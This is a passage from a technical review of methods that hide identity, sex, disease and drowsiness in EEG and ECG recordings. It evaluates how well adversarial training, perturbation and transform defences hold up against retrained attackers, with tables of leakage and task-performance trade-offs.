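| Error rate | Six electrodes | One electrode | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the user, random forest | 15.5% | 23.8% | 50% |
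| Verifying the user, naive Bayes | 21.8% | 26.4% | 50% |
| Detecting alcoholism, random forest | 24.5% | 42.1% | 50% |
| Detecting alcoholism, naive Bayes | 31.8% | 54.9% | 50% |

With the random forest, switching to one electrode removed 69% of the attacker's advantage over chance and 24% of the system's advantage. Matovu and Serwadda describe the remaining leakage as close to random guessing, but with only 25 people in the test, an error rate of 42.1% could reflect either no leakage or a moderate amount. Hanisch and colleagues also note that the study has no systematic way to find a good set of features.

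For almost a quarter of users, the study's statistical test failed to show that the six-electrode features revealed less about alcoholism than about identity. The study claims that the features revealed significantly more about alcoholism for these users, but the test result does not support that.

### Replacing identity with an average

Liu and colleagues worked with the same collection but made identity the secret and alcoholism something to preserve. Yao's filter needs a class of recordings without the sensitive attribute, such as the controls. No such class exists for identity, because every recording comes from someone. They therefore created "dummy identities" by averaging:

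1. They turned each recording into a colour image of the scalp, with theta, alpha and beta power as red, green and blue.
2. They divided the training data into ten groups, one for each combination of alcoholism status and picture condition.
3. Within each group, they averaged the spectra of several people, which blurs individual differences but keeps what the group has in common.
4. They trained a generator to turn real images into images that resemble these averages, and a second generator to turn them back.
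5. An extra classifier penalised the generators if an image's predicted alcoholism status changed in translation.

They also tried the method without the extra classifier, with one that preserved the picture condition, and with one that preserved both attributes. The alcoholism column below shows the average of the accuracies for patients and controls.

| What the extra classifier preserved | Identity | Alcoholism | Picture condition |
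|---|---|---|---|
| Original EEG, no translation | 97.5% | 93.4% | 61.7% |
| Nothing | 0.5% | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| Alcoholism | 9.2% | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| Picture condition | 21.2% | 70.6% | 52.6% |
| Both | 49.0% | 79.0% | 50.4% |
| Chance | about 1% | 50% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the disguised images that preserve information about alcoholism hide about 90% of identity information. But that figure is the fall in accuracy of one classifier, which was trained only on original images from the same people.

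The design gives reason to doubt that identity is gone, because the second generator is trained to rebuild the original image from the disguised one. If it could do this perfectly, the disguised image would have to contain everything in the original, including identity, in a form the old classifier could not read.

The version without an extra classifier is the most relevant to hiding disease. It reduced alcoholism detection to chance, although it was not designed to do so, while detection of the picture condition stayed well above chance. However, the picture-task classifier lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The alcoholism classifier was trained only on original images, so this result has the same weakness as the identity result.

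### Removing drowsiness

*Adversarial Feature Learning in Brain Interfacing* used adversarial training to remove signs of drowsiness from brain signals. The aim was reliability rather than privacy, because a brain-controlled speller works less well as its user tires. The speller flashes letters five times a second and looks for the brain's response to the letter the user wants.

Nineteen healthy people used the speller for five 11-minute blocks. Their average ratings of boredom and sleepiness rose over the hour, so the researchers used the block number as a proxy for drowsiness. For each person, they trained a network on the first three blocks, with an adversary trained to predict the block number, and tested the speller on the last two.

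| Adversary's weight λ | Block identified | AUC for detecting the wanted letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 0.786 |
| 0.01 | 44.0% | 0.807 |
| 0.05 | 39.7% | 0.799 |
| 0.1 | 38.2% | 0.801 |
| Chance | 33.3% | 0.500 |

The strongest setting removed about two thirds of the adversary's advantage, and letter detection improved slightly. This improvement was statistically significant at all three settings and largest at the weakest one.

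The leakage figures come from the single-layer adversary used in training, and a stronger attacker might recover more information. They also cover only the first three blocks, when people were least sleepy. Block number is an imperfect proxy for drowsiness, because electrode contact and practice can also change over an hour.

Even the remaining 38.2% accuracy could matter, because an attacker can combine the guesses from the 1,500 EEG windows in a block. If errors were independent and evenly spread over the wrong blocks, the most common guess would be right more than 99% of the time. Real windows overlap and share noise, so the true figure would be lower.

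### Stress, emotion and other diseases

A state comes and goes, so a device can hide it by altering only part of a recording. Hanisch and colleagues describe such a system, built by Saleheen and colleagues. A model estimates from moment to moment whether the wearer is talking, running, smoking or stressed. When a segment is likely to reveal a private state, the system replaces it with plausible data from a harmless one. This limits what attackers can learn from the replacements, but only if the attackers use the same type of model, a dynamic Bayesian network. The method also needs the complete recording in advance, so it cannot protect a live stream.

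Beyond these examples, few studies seem to hide emotion, depression or another disease while preserving a different task. It is much more common to preserve information about the condition and hide something else. The bipolar disorder study, for example, tried to hide the speaker's identity while preserving signs of agitation. *REAN* (2026) alters ECGs to hide identity while preserving the diagnosis of abnormal heart rhythms. It reports that re-identification fell from 0.964 to chance with no detectable loss in diagnosis, because the waveform changes that hide identity are almost unrelated to those that affect diagnosis. This does not show that a device could hide the heart condition and still perform another task.

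### How states and diseases differ from identity

A laboratory knows exactly who wore the headset, but it has to infer mood from a questionnaire, or drowsiness from the time of day. Errors in these labels make leakage look smaller than it is. If an attacker guesses the true mood correctly with probability *a*, and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy for two equally common moods is

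*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With a quarter of the labels wrong, an attacker who is right 90% of the time appears to be right 70% of the time. One who is right 60% of the time appears to be right 55% of the time, which researchers could easily mistake for chance in a small study. The adversary used to train the encoder learns from the same faulty labels.

Methods that remove differences between people, such as subtracting each person's average, also leave in information about states like mood and drowsiness. To hide a state, the encoder has to produce similar representations for recordings of the same person in different states.

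Hiding a state can conflict with the task when the state alters the signal the task uses. Suppose a speller picks the intended letter 90% of the time when its user is alert and 60% when drowsy, and the user is drowsy half the time. Anyone who knows the intended text can infer drowsiness from the mistakes. If the encoder cannot raise accuracy for the drowsy user, it can hide drowsiness only by lowering accuracy for the alert user to 60%, which reduces the average from 75% to 60%. The drowsiness experiment avoided this loss, perhaps because its network learned to rely on parts of the brain response that stay stable.

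A disease can interfere in the same way. *Universal Joint Feature Extraction for P300 EEG Classification using Multi-task Autoencoder* (2018) used the New York collection to study the brain's response to target pictures. It left out everyone with alcoholism, in case the condition had affected their signals.

Whether signs of a disease should be kept or removed depends on who receives the data. A clinic may need signs of alcoholism that an employer's login system should never receive. One protected version of a recording therefore can't serve every recipient, and if an archive removes signs of a disease from its only copy, researchers can't later use that recording to study the disease.

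### Attributes that nobody listed

Training against an adversary protects only attributes for which the developer has labels. Gomasta and colleagues did not test whether NeuroPriv hides depression or drowsiness. *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) adds a small disturbance to the EEG so that new classifiers cannot learn several private attributes from it. This method also defines a separate classifier for each of those attributes.

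Any list of sensitive attributes is bound to be incomplete. Researchers have used ECG to estimate age, sex, race and emotion, according to *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (2024), and Hanisch and colleagues also list stress and cocaine use. An encoder that reveals nothing about sex could still reveal a diagnosis in full if the disease is equally common in men and women.

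Removing all information about identity would also hide any lasting disease, but the removal has to be complete. If an encoder removed everything about identity except whether the person has alcoholism, an attacker could name the right one of the 122 people in the New York collection 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% by guessing. The encoder would probably pass an identity test, even though its output would reveal every diagnosis. Even complete removal of identity would not hide mood or drowsiness.

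If identity leaks, an attacker may not need to detect the disease in the signal. *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* describes someone who contributes ECGs to two research datasets, one that lists sex and date of birth and one that lists zip code. An attacker can combine the two records by matching the ECGs. The same match could attach a diagnosis from one dataset to a recording in the other.

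New classifiers can also appear long after a recording becomes public. Akinci, Celik and Ertugrul (2026) built an alcoholism classifier from the New York recordings about three decades after they were collected (*Impact of Validation Strategy on Machine Learning Performance in EEG-Based Alcoholism Classification*). They used 300 one-second trials, half from people with alcoholism, and described each by statistics of the waveform and its frequency bands. Their best model was right 78.3% of the time, with an AUC of 0.868. If some people had trials in both the training and test data, part of that accuracy may come from recognising those people rather than detecting alcoholism.

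Alcoholism was a known label in this collection from the start, so the people in it faced no new disclosure. The greater risk is to people whose EEG was released for another purpose, because an attacker can train a disease classifier on publicly labelled data and run it on their recordings. Matovu and Serwadda point out that attackers can find similar training data for other attributes. Once a recording is released, its owner can't remove another attribute from the copies that others already hold.

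## Does the protection hold against an attacker who retrains?

Many protection methods look successful because researchers measure leakage with the same classifier that each method was trained to defeat. An attacker can instead train a new classifier on the protected data.

### A warning from text

The best-known demonstration comes from research on text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative, with an adversary that tried to infer the author's race. Both labels were balanced, so chance was 50%. (The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.)

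When Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder without an adversary, a classifier could infer race from its representations 64.5% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the adversary's accuracy to 49.0%, which suggested that no information about race remained. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. They found the same gap for sex and age.

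The new classifier was no larger than the adversary, but it was trained on the output of an encoder that had stopped changing. During adversarial training, the encoder changes after each adversary update, so the adversary is always slightly out of date. This lag is one way an adversary's loss can understate leakage, as the lower bound derived earlier allows.

Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%. But in a version of the data where race and sentiment were correlated, enlarging the adversary from 300 to 5,000 hidden units raised the new classifier's accuracy from 60.6% to 69.4%. Tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly tended to contain rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the network had seen these words too seldom during training to remove what they reveal.

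That experiment used a single-layer network from 2018, but newer methods fail in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, tested six adversarial methods on motion-sensor recordings, with the person's activity as the task and sex and identity as the sensitive attributes. They measured how much of a classifier's gain over guessing survives the protection:

share kept = (accuracy on protected data − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy on original data − accuracy of guessing).

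When measured with the methods' own adversaries, this share was 0% to 18% for sex and 0% to 7% for identity. When measured with new classifiers trained on the protected recordings, it was 56% to 66% for sex and 31% to 50% for identity. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a simple classifier trained afterwards recovered attributes that adversarial training was meant to remove, although it usually recovered less when the adversary had more weight.

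### REAN: fooling fixed classifiers

*REAN*, the ECG method that appeared to hide identity without affecting diagnosis, is a recent example with unusually complete tests. Its data came from 186 people in four public databases. The researchers cut the recordings into eight-second windows of 2,000 measurements and rescaled each window to a fixed range. A neural network then adds a small change to each window:

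*x̂* = *x* + 0.08 · tanh(δ(*x*)).

Here δ(*x*) is the network's output. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no measurement can change by more than 0.08.

The training objective is

L<sub>rhythm</sub> − L<sub>private</sub> + distortion,

with a weight on each term. L<sub>rhythm</sub> is the loss of a classifier that diagnoses the heart rhythm, and L<sub>private</sub> is the combined loss of three classifiers that predict identity, sex and age group. The distortion term keeps the new waveform close to the original.

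This resembles adversarial training, except that the researchers trained all four classifiers on clean ECGs beforehand and then froze them. The classifiers therefore never adapt to the network's changes, and the network only has to find changes that make three of them give wrong answers.

The losses suggest that this is what it learned. An identity classifier with no information could give each of the 186 people equal probability, for a loss of ln 186, or 5.2. REAN raised the loss from 0.23 to 42.6, so the classifier had become confidently wrong.

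### Are identity and diagnosis at right angles?

The researchers explain REAN's success geometrically. For each of 4,000 clean windows, they computed two gradients, one showing which small changes to the waveform most affect the diagnostic loss and the other showing the same for the privacy loss. The average angle between the gradients was 89.8°. They infer that the waveform can be changed to hide the person while leaving the diagnosis almost unchanged.

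A near-right angle between the gradients is weak evidence for this, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. In *n* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. For 2,000 dimensions that is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs lie within 2.5° of a right angle. The measured gradients were less consistently close to 90°. With one design of identity classifier, a sixth of the windows had angles more than 10° away from 90°, which almost never happens with random directions.

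The researchers acknowledge that random directions are also nearly perpendicular, and they rely on a comparison with noise. Random noise lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.998 to 0.616, while it was 0.999 with REAN. But the noise distorted the waveform by 24%, compared with 5.6% for REAN. REAN's training also explicitly rewarded a correct diagnosis, whereas the noise was added without regard to diagnosis.

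Right angles also guarantee little for changes of a realistic size. If *d* is the change to the waveform, the diagnostic loss is approximately

L(*x* + *d*) ≈ L(*x*) + *g* · *d* + ½ *d*<sup>T</sup>H*d*,

where *g* is the gradient and H describes how the loss curves. When *d* is perpendicular to *g*, the middle term is zero. The last term remains, and it grows with the square of the change.

The researchers tested the idea more directly by training a version of REAN without the diagnostic term, so that it only hid the private attributes and limited distortion. This version changed the waveform about as much as the full version, but diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.810, compared with 0.974 for the full version. Always answering "normal" would score about 0.77. Explicit training to preserve the diagnosis therefore seems to matter more than the geometry.

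### REAN under stronger attacks

The researchers went on to test several kinds of attacker. Each score below is the accuracy on single eight-second windows.

| Attacker | Identity | Sex | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers, clean ECGs | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| Original classifiers, protected ECGs | 0.000 | 0.142 | 0.044 |
| Original classifiers after a learned noise filter | 0.036 | 0.560 | 0.398 |
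| Three classifiers of other designs | 0.026–0.092 | 0.432–0.598 | 0.276–0.422 |
| Retrained, 20% of training data protected | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.672 |
| Retrained, 50% protected | 0.726 | 0.818 | 0.702 |
| Retrained, all protected | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.840 |
| Chance | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

REAN removed only about 8% of a fully retrained attacker's advantage over chance, for both identity and sex. Even without retraining on protected ECGs, classifiers of other designs identified people 5 to 17 times as often as chance.

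The sex score of 0.142 is low, but it shows a leak, because the classifier is wrong so consistently that an attacker can reverse its answers and be right 85.8% of the time. That accuracy is possible only if the protected recordings retain at least 0.41 of the 1 bit that describes a person's sex. The attacker can find out that the answers need reversing from a few protected recordings of people whose sex they know. The researchers point out this problem. The score also depended on the sample, since the same classifier scored 0.488, close to chance, in a larger test with 20,000 windows.

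An identity score of zero is less informative. Ruling out one person among 186 gives an attacker almost nothing.

Anyone with a copy of REAN and some labelled clean ECGs can create protected training data, because REAN is the same for everyone and needs no secret key. The researchers nevertheless call the fully retrained attack a worst case, because it requires a complete set of labelled, protected ECGs. They also describe 0.886 as an upper bound, although a better classifier or a longer recording could raise it. However, the training and test windows came from the same recordings, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising the recording rather than the heart.

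In their discussion, the researchers attribute the remaining leak to REAN being deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), but that is only part of the explanation, because a deterministic method that gave every recording the same output would hide everything. To hide identity, a method has to make recordings from different people hard to tell apart, and REAN's small changes evidently leave most of them distinguishable.

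### Replacing the recording at random

*PASS* does make different people's data overlap. It replaces each recording *x* with a real recording *x*′ from a fixed set of 4,096, chosen at random with probability

P(*x*′ | *x*) ∝ exp(cos(f(*x*), g(*x*′)) / 0.01),

where f(*x*) and g(*x*′) are learned embeddings. Training favours replacements with the same activity. It also spreads the replacements for each person, and for each sex, as widely as possible over the set. If walking recordings from two people lead to the same mixture of replacements, a new classifier has nothing to learn from them.

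On the motion data, retrained attackers kept 0% of their gain over guessing for both sex and identity, while activity recognition kept 98.1%. Any score below guessing counts as zero on this measure, so REAN's 0.142 for sex would also have counted as perfect protection.

A more basic limitation for medicine is that the recipient gets someone else's recording, which may have the right activity label but not the details a doctor would look for in this patient. The 4,096 people or recordings in the replacement set also need protection, because the method releases the recordings unaltered.

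### Making identity "unlearnable"

REAN tries to make identity classifiers fail on protected data. Another approach makes people easier to tell apart by adding the same artificial pattern to every training recording from one person. A classifier can then learn the pattern instead of the person's brain activity, in which case it fails on recordings without the pattern.

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, developed two versions for EEG. One computes a separate perturbation for each trial. The other, called user-wise, computes one perturbation δ<sub>u</sub> for each person and adds it to all of that person's trials. It minimises

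‖task(*x* + δ<sub>u</sub>) − task(*x*)‖² + β · L<sub>id</sub>(*x* + δ<sub>u</sub>, *u*) + γ · ‖δ<sub>u</sub>‖.

The first term keeps the task classifier's output the same, and the last keeps the perturbation small. The middle term is the loss of an identity classifier, with the opposite sign to the one in REAN. A lower loss means the perturbation makes person *u* easier to recognise.

Across seven datasets and three network designs, average identification accuracy fell from 70.0% to 21.4% with trial-by-trial perturbations and to 19.6% with user-wise ones. Task accuracy fell by less than three points. The researchers had computed the perturbations with a network called EEGNet, and protection was weaker against a recurrent network, which has a very different design. Its average identification accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 48.3% with trial-by-trial perturbations, and to 25.6% with user-wise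 ones.

*Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* extended the idea to identity, sex and previous experience with brain-computer interfaces. The method adds three patterns to each person's EEG, one for each attribute. In a test with 54 people, classifiers trained on the perturbed data predicted sex and experience at about chance. They identified people 3% to 10% of the time, compared with 26% to 49% without the added patterns. Average task accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

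#### Four kinds of perturbation

In *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) perturbed only the training data and tested on clean recordings from later sessions or blocks. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets and three network designs.

| Pattern added to each person's training data | Identity | Task |
|---|---|---|
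| None | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| Fixed random noise | 12.6% | 67.9% |
| Square wave that encodes a random number | 11.1% | 67.4% |
| Pattern that makes an identity classifier right | 9.1% | 67.8% |
| Pattern that makes three identity classifiers wrong | 11.0% | 67.8% |
| Chance for identity | about 7% | – |

The patterns also worked against older methods that use hand-designed features. Simple random noise was the least robust, because an attacker could weaken its effect by shifting the training recordings in time or shuffling pieces of them. The other three were more robust, though not always. When the attacker used time shifts, one network trained on BCI IV 2a data with the third kind of pattern identified people 30.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

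The same study retested the earlier user-wise method. Chen, Li and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, report that the original experiments had perturbed the test recordings too. With clean test recordings, the method protected well in only one of nine combinations of dataset and network. On the dataset with 109 people, identification accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its original value for all three networks.

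#### What the attacker must not have

These patterns protect people in one realistic situation. If a laboratory publishes a labelled, perturbed dataset and someone later trains a classifier directly on it, that classifier will probably fail to identify a participant from a clean recording.

The protection does not hold against an attacker who trains on clean labelled recordings, because these contain no artificial pattern to learn. If the laboratory used the same pattern in two releases, it could even reduce privacy by linking them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that user-wise perturbations can serve as features for identifying people. Similarly, a pattern shared by everyone of the same sex would reveal a person's sex to anyone who recognised it.

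An attacker may also be able to remove a user-wise pattern. The published labels show which trials belong to the same person. If an attacker averages 100 trials from one person, the parts of the EEG that vary independently between trials shrink to about a tenth of their original size. The added pattern is identical in every trial, so it stays at full strength. In several of Chen, Li and colleagues' experiments, its amplitude was half the standard deviation of the EEG, which would make it easy to see in the average. The attacker could then subtract it and train on nearly clean data. Chen, Li and colleagues tested robustness to time shifts, shuffling, spatial filtering and adversarial training, but not to this attack.

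The identity information is therefore still in the data. The pattern only diverts a classifier that learns in the usual way.

### Two EEG defences, each tested against the other's attackers

Muhaimin and Nagarajan compared the user-wise perturbation of Meng and colleagues with their own Riemannian transform, which equalises the average and spread of people's covariance matrices. They rebuilt the perturbation on the nine-person BCI IV 2a dataset and tested both defences against attackers that used covariance and against EEGNet, which works on the waveform.

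| Defence | Best covariance attacker, before | After | EEGNet, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-wise perturbation | 90.8% | 90.8% | 68.7% | 8.5% |
| Riemannian transform | 90.8% | 15.6% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Chance | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The two EEGNet baselines differ because Muhaimin and Nagarajan followed Meng and colleagues' procedure for the perturbation and their own for the transform, so the "after" scores for EEGNet are not directly comparable. But each defence works well against the attackers its designers planned for and does little or nothing against the others.

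The perturbation probably fails because it is small and covariance ignores timing. EEGNet can learn a faint waveform that occurs at the same moment in every trial. Covariance adds up power over the whole trial, and power grows with the square of amplitude, so a perturbation uncorrelated with the EEG and one tenth its amplitude would add only about 1% to the power.

The transform has the opposite weakness, because it mixes the channels within a trial but does not change their frequencies. If one person's rhythm peaks at 9 cycles per second and another's at 11, that difference remains after mixing, and a network that receives the waveform can use it. An attacker that used only the power in each channel still identified people in 72.7% of trials after the transform, compared with 84.3% before.

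Protection was better but still incomplete on the larger OpenBMI dataset, which has 54 people. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 38.1% and the channel-power attacker's from 69.0% to 33.6%, where chance is 1.9%.

An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so the relevant scores for BCI IV 2a are 90.8% for the perturbation and at least 83.3% for the transform. Muhaimin and Nagarajan leave open whether one release can be protected against both kinds of attacker. Combining the two defences is not straightforward, because their transform alters every session, while the perturbation is designed for training data that an attacker will compare with clean recordings.

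### What a sound test requires

Researchers who disguise speakers' voices have faced the same problem for longer. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) distinguishes three kinds of attacker by what they know. An ignorant attacker does not know that the voices have been altered. A semi-informed attacker knows the method but not the target voice chosen for each speaker, and an informed attacker knows both. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) found that the attacker's error rates fell substantially for every system when the attacker trained on altered speech. Its organisers warn that testing with an attacker trained on original speech gives "a false impression of protection".

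For biosignals, the test should match the resources an attacker could have. Results can differ greatly across the three scenarios that Mehlman and Narayanan used to test SAFE.

| Attacker trains on | Attacker identifies | When this happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Protected data | The attacker has old recordings but not the protection software | REAN: 0.000 |
| Protected data | Clean data | A clean recording appears after a protected dataset is published | Four EEG perturbations: 9–13% |
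| Protected data | Protected data | The attacker can run the software or has two protected releases | REAN: 0.886 |

If the protection software is public, the last row is essential. Researchers should freeze the protection first and then train the attacker from scratch, preferably on recordings not used to train the protection, as Elazar and Goldberg recommend. They should also report how leakage changes with the amount of protected data the attacker has. In REAN's results, a training set with only 20% protected data raised identification from zero to 59%.

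The attackers need to be varied and competent. For EEG, they should include at least one that uses the waveform, one that uses power and one that uses covariance. Each should first succeed on clean data, because otherwise its failure on protected data is not evidence that the protection works. In Meng and colleagues' study, the recurrent network identified only 2.4% of trials from 109 people before any perturbation, so its similar score afterwards doesn't show whether the defence works.

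The headline result should come from the strongest attacker, not the average, and any choice of settings should favor the attacker. Muhaimin and Nagarajan chose their transform's settings using only the first session, but let one attacker use whichever setting worked best on the second. This slightly overstates how strong the attacker would be in practice, which is safer than understating it.

A score can hide a leak, as REAN's 0.142 for sex did, and so can a threshold. Muhaimin and Nagarajan also tried a published attack that decides whether a trial belongs to one particular person or to any of 53 others. After protection, the attack was still right 98% of the time, but only because it almost always answered "someone else". It wrongly rejected 98.9% of the target person's trials and wrongly accepted 0.01% of the others. The average of these two error rates was 49.4%, close to the 50% expected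 by chance. This does not establish that identity is gone, because a lower threshold might have worked much better. The test should therefore also report AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

An attacker that tries to identify people should train on recordings from one day, test on recordings from another, and combine all the windows it would have from one person. An attacker that infers sex, age or disease should train and test on different people.

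Even a good set of attackers gives only a lower bound on leakage, and the developer of a defence has little reason to search for the attack that breaks it. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) therefore asked other teams to build attackers against existing voice disguises, whereas earlier rounds had asked teams to build better disguises. It measured each disguise's privacy by the lowest error rate that any attacker achieved.

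## What does removal cost the task?

Almost any method can lower leakage if it is allowed to reduce task performance, so a leakage score means little without a task score from the same release.

### Trade-off curves

Most methods have a setting for how strongly they remove information, such as λ in adversarial training or the length of TIBECG's bottleneck. Each value gives a utility and a leakage, and these pairs form a trade-off curve. Chen and Seita measured 21 points on this curve for each ECG lead. Sex is easier to predict from the original waveform than from the diagnostic scores alone. In the median over leads, shortening the bottleneck from 2,500 positions to 250 closed about ten points of this gap for each point of diagnostic utility lost. Shortening it from 250 to 50 closed fewer than three points of the gap for each point lost.

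One method dominates another if it leaks no more sensitive information, performs at least as well on the task, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Nobody has a reason to choose a dominated method. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them depends on how much a user values privacy.

Doing better at a fixed level of utility is a weaker result than dominance. Chen and Seita compared methods that kept at least 95% of utility. On lead III, TIBECG closed 32.1% of the age gap and kept 96.7% of utility, while random noise closed 21.5% and kept 97.2%. TIBECG protects age better, but a hospital could still choose noise for the extra half point of diagnostic performance. Dominance also becomes rarer when there are several attributes to hide. On lead II, lengthening the bottleneck from 110 to 120 positions raised the share of the gap closed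 for sex from 34% to 48% but lowered it for age from 29% to 25%.

Many studies report only one point on the trade-off between task performance and leakage. Suppose that, on the same data, method A keeps 98% of task performance and leaves 27% of the leakage, while method B keeps 85% and leaves 6%. These two points don't show which method is better without results for A at stronger settings. If A could leave 6% of the leakage while keeping 90% of task performance, it would be the better method. If its task performance collapsed before leakage fell to 20%, B would be the only choice for a user who needs low leakage.

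A single result may also differ from its baseline by chance. When Gomasta and colleagues added noise to their headset features at five strengths, the identity score fell steadily from 0.718 to 0.594, but the task score varied between 0.585 and 0.617 without a trend. NeuroPriv's reported task loss of 0.007 is smaller than that variation, so it is consistent with no loss or with a loss of a few hundredths.

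### One scale for different studies

Raw scores from different studies are hard to compare because chance levels and starting points differ. *PASS* measured leakage as the share of the original advantage over chance that remains after protection, and the same measure can be applied to the task to adjust for these differences. For NeuroPriv, the identity share is (0.206 − 0.028)/(0.692 − 0.028), or 27%, and the task share is (0.781 − 0.500)/(0.788 − 0.500), or 98%.

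A simple benchmark on this scale is a device that sends the original data for a random 30% of trials and nothing for the rest. The attacker and the task classifier would each keep 30% of their advantage per trial, since both have to guess on the missing trials. A method is better than this benchmark only if its task share is larger than its leakage share.

Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, trained a network to rewrite sleep EEG from 35 people so that software could still recognise the five stages of sleep but not the sleeper. As in REAN, the network trained against a frozen identity classifier, whose accuracy dropped from 86% to 3%, which is chance. A new identity classifier trained on the rewritten EEG reached 65%, whereas retraining the sleep-stage classifier in the same way raised its accuracy only from 76% to 77%, compared with 78% on the original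 EEG.

| Method and data | Attacker trained on | Identity leakage remaining | Task advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroPriv, 36 people | Protected features | 27% | 98% |
| Riemannian transform, BCI IV 2a, 9 people | Protected EEG, covariance | 6% | 85% |
| Riemannian transform, BCI IV 2a | Protected EEG, waveform | 87% | 85% |
| Riemannian transform, OpenBMI, 54 people | Protected EEG, covariance | 9% | 86% |
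| Riemannian transform, OpenBMI | Protected EEG, waveform | 47% | 86% |
| Euclidean alignment, BCI IV 2a | Protected EEG, covariance | 73% | 106% |
| SAFE, GigaDB, 52 people | Protected EEG | 64% | 84% |
| Sleep EEG rewriting, 35 people | Clean EEG | about 0% | 97% |
| Sleep EEG rewriting | Protected EEG | 75% | 98% |
| REAN, 186 people | Clean ECG | about 0% | 100% |
| REAN | Protected ECG | 92% | 100% |

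(The task score for REAN is the AUC for diagnosis. For sleep, chance is 20%. Always guessing the most common stage would score higher, but even if it scored 50%, the retrained classifier would keep 96% of its advantage.)

Every row beats the crude rule, several only slightly, except the Riemannian transform against a waveform attacker on BCI IV 2a, which roughly matches it. Task losses are small in the last four rows, but most of the identity information is still available to a retrained attacker.

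The choice of attacker can also change which method seems to dominate. *REAN* tested four methods against attackers trained on clean ECGs. Plain Gaussian noise left 6% of the attackers' identity advantage and 23% of the diagnostic advantage. REACT, which learns what noise to add to each recording, left 21% and 81%, and a method by Lee and colleagues left 91% and 100%. REAN itself left about 0% and 100%, and dominates the other three. But the researchers retrained attackers only on REAN's output, which raised its identity share to 92%, close to the 91% that Lee and colleagues' method left with the weaker attackers. Nobody knows how REACT or plain noise would fare against retrained attackers, so the ranking holds only for attackers trained on clean ECGs.

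### What the common scale hides

The studies' tests differ in difficulty, even when their results are put on one scale. The Riemannian attackers had to recognise a person on a later day. REAN's attackers worked within the same recordings, and the 36 headset users had only one session each. In one of Tai's tests of the BIOT encoder, even a short gap in time between the reference and test windows lowered identification accuracy from 91.6% to 81.6%.

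Group size also matters when comparing attackers' accuracies, because chance accuracy is lower in a larger group. With the Riemannian transform, one attacker's 6% accuracy is 1.4 times chance, while another's 9% is 5.3 times chance. With NeuroPriv, the factor is 7.4. Group size affects accuracy on unprotected data too. Muhaimin and Nagarajan found that one neural-network attacker's accuracy on unprotected OpenBMI recordings fell from 87% with nine people to 66% with all 54.

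When the original score is close to chance, the scale magnifies small differences. In the headset noise experiment, the task classifier started only 0.108 above chance, so scores from 0.585 to 0.617 correspond to 79% to 108% of its original advantage over chance.

The choice of task classifier matters almost as much as the choice of attacker. Muhaimin and Nagarajan fixed one decoder per dataset in advance, so they could not pick a flattering one afterwards. On OpenBMI that decoder kept 86% of its advantage, but the other three kept 83%, 65% and 54%. A laboratory that already uses one of those three would lose more than the table suggests. A laboratory that started from unfiltered EEG and chose the best decoder both before and after protection would keep 74%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With only nine people in BCI IV 2a, the 95% confidence interval for the loss in decoding runs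 from 3.7 to 12.1 points, so the share kept could be from about 74% to 92%.

The share of leakage that remains also depends on what counts as zero. If zero is what the diagnostic scores reveal on their own, TIBECG's median result closes 35% of the gap for sex and leaves 65%. If zero is chance, the drop in AUC from 0.792 to 0.744 leaves 84% of the leakage. Chen and Seita use the first definition, which is reasonable for a service that must receive the diagnosis anyway, but their 65% is not comparable with NeuroPriv's 27%.

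Finally, an average can hide people who got little protection. Fuhrmeister and colleagues found that new attackers identified a few sleepers much more reliably than the rest. The sleep-stage classifier that the network had trained with partly determined which sleepers these were. The researchers suggest finding such people before a release and leaving their recordings out.

### Two shapes of curve

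The Riemannian transform has two main settings, which have different effects. Mean alignment moves each person's average covariance matrix towards a common one, and scatter whitening gives everyone's trials a similar spread. Muhaimin and Nagarajan varied each setting while holding the others at their chosen values. The results are for BCI IV 2a, where chance accuracy is 11.1% for the attacker and 25% for decoding.

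| Setting varied | Strength | Best covariance attacker | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alignment | 0 | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| | 0.4 | 23.1% | 59.9% |
| | 0.9 (chosen) | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| | 1.0 | 15.7% | 64.7% |
| Scatter whitening | 0.20 | 20.2% | 68.9% |
| | 0.35 (chosen) | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| | 0.55 | 13.2% | 60.2% |
| | 0.70 | 12.8% | 55.2% |
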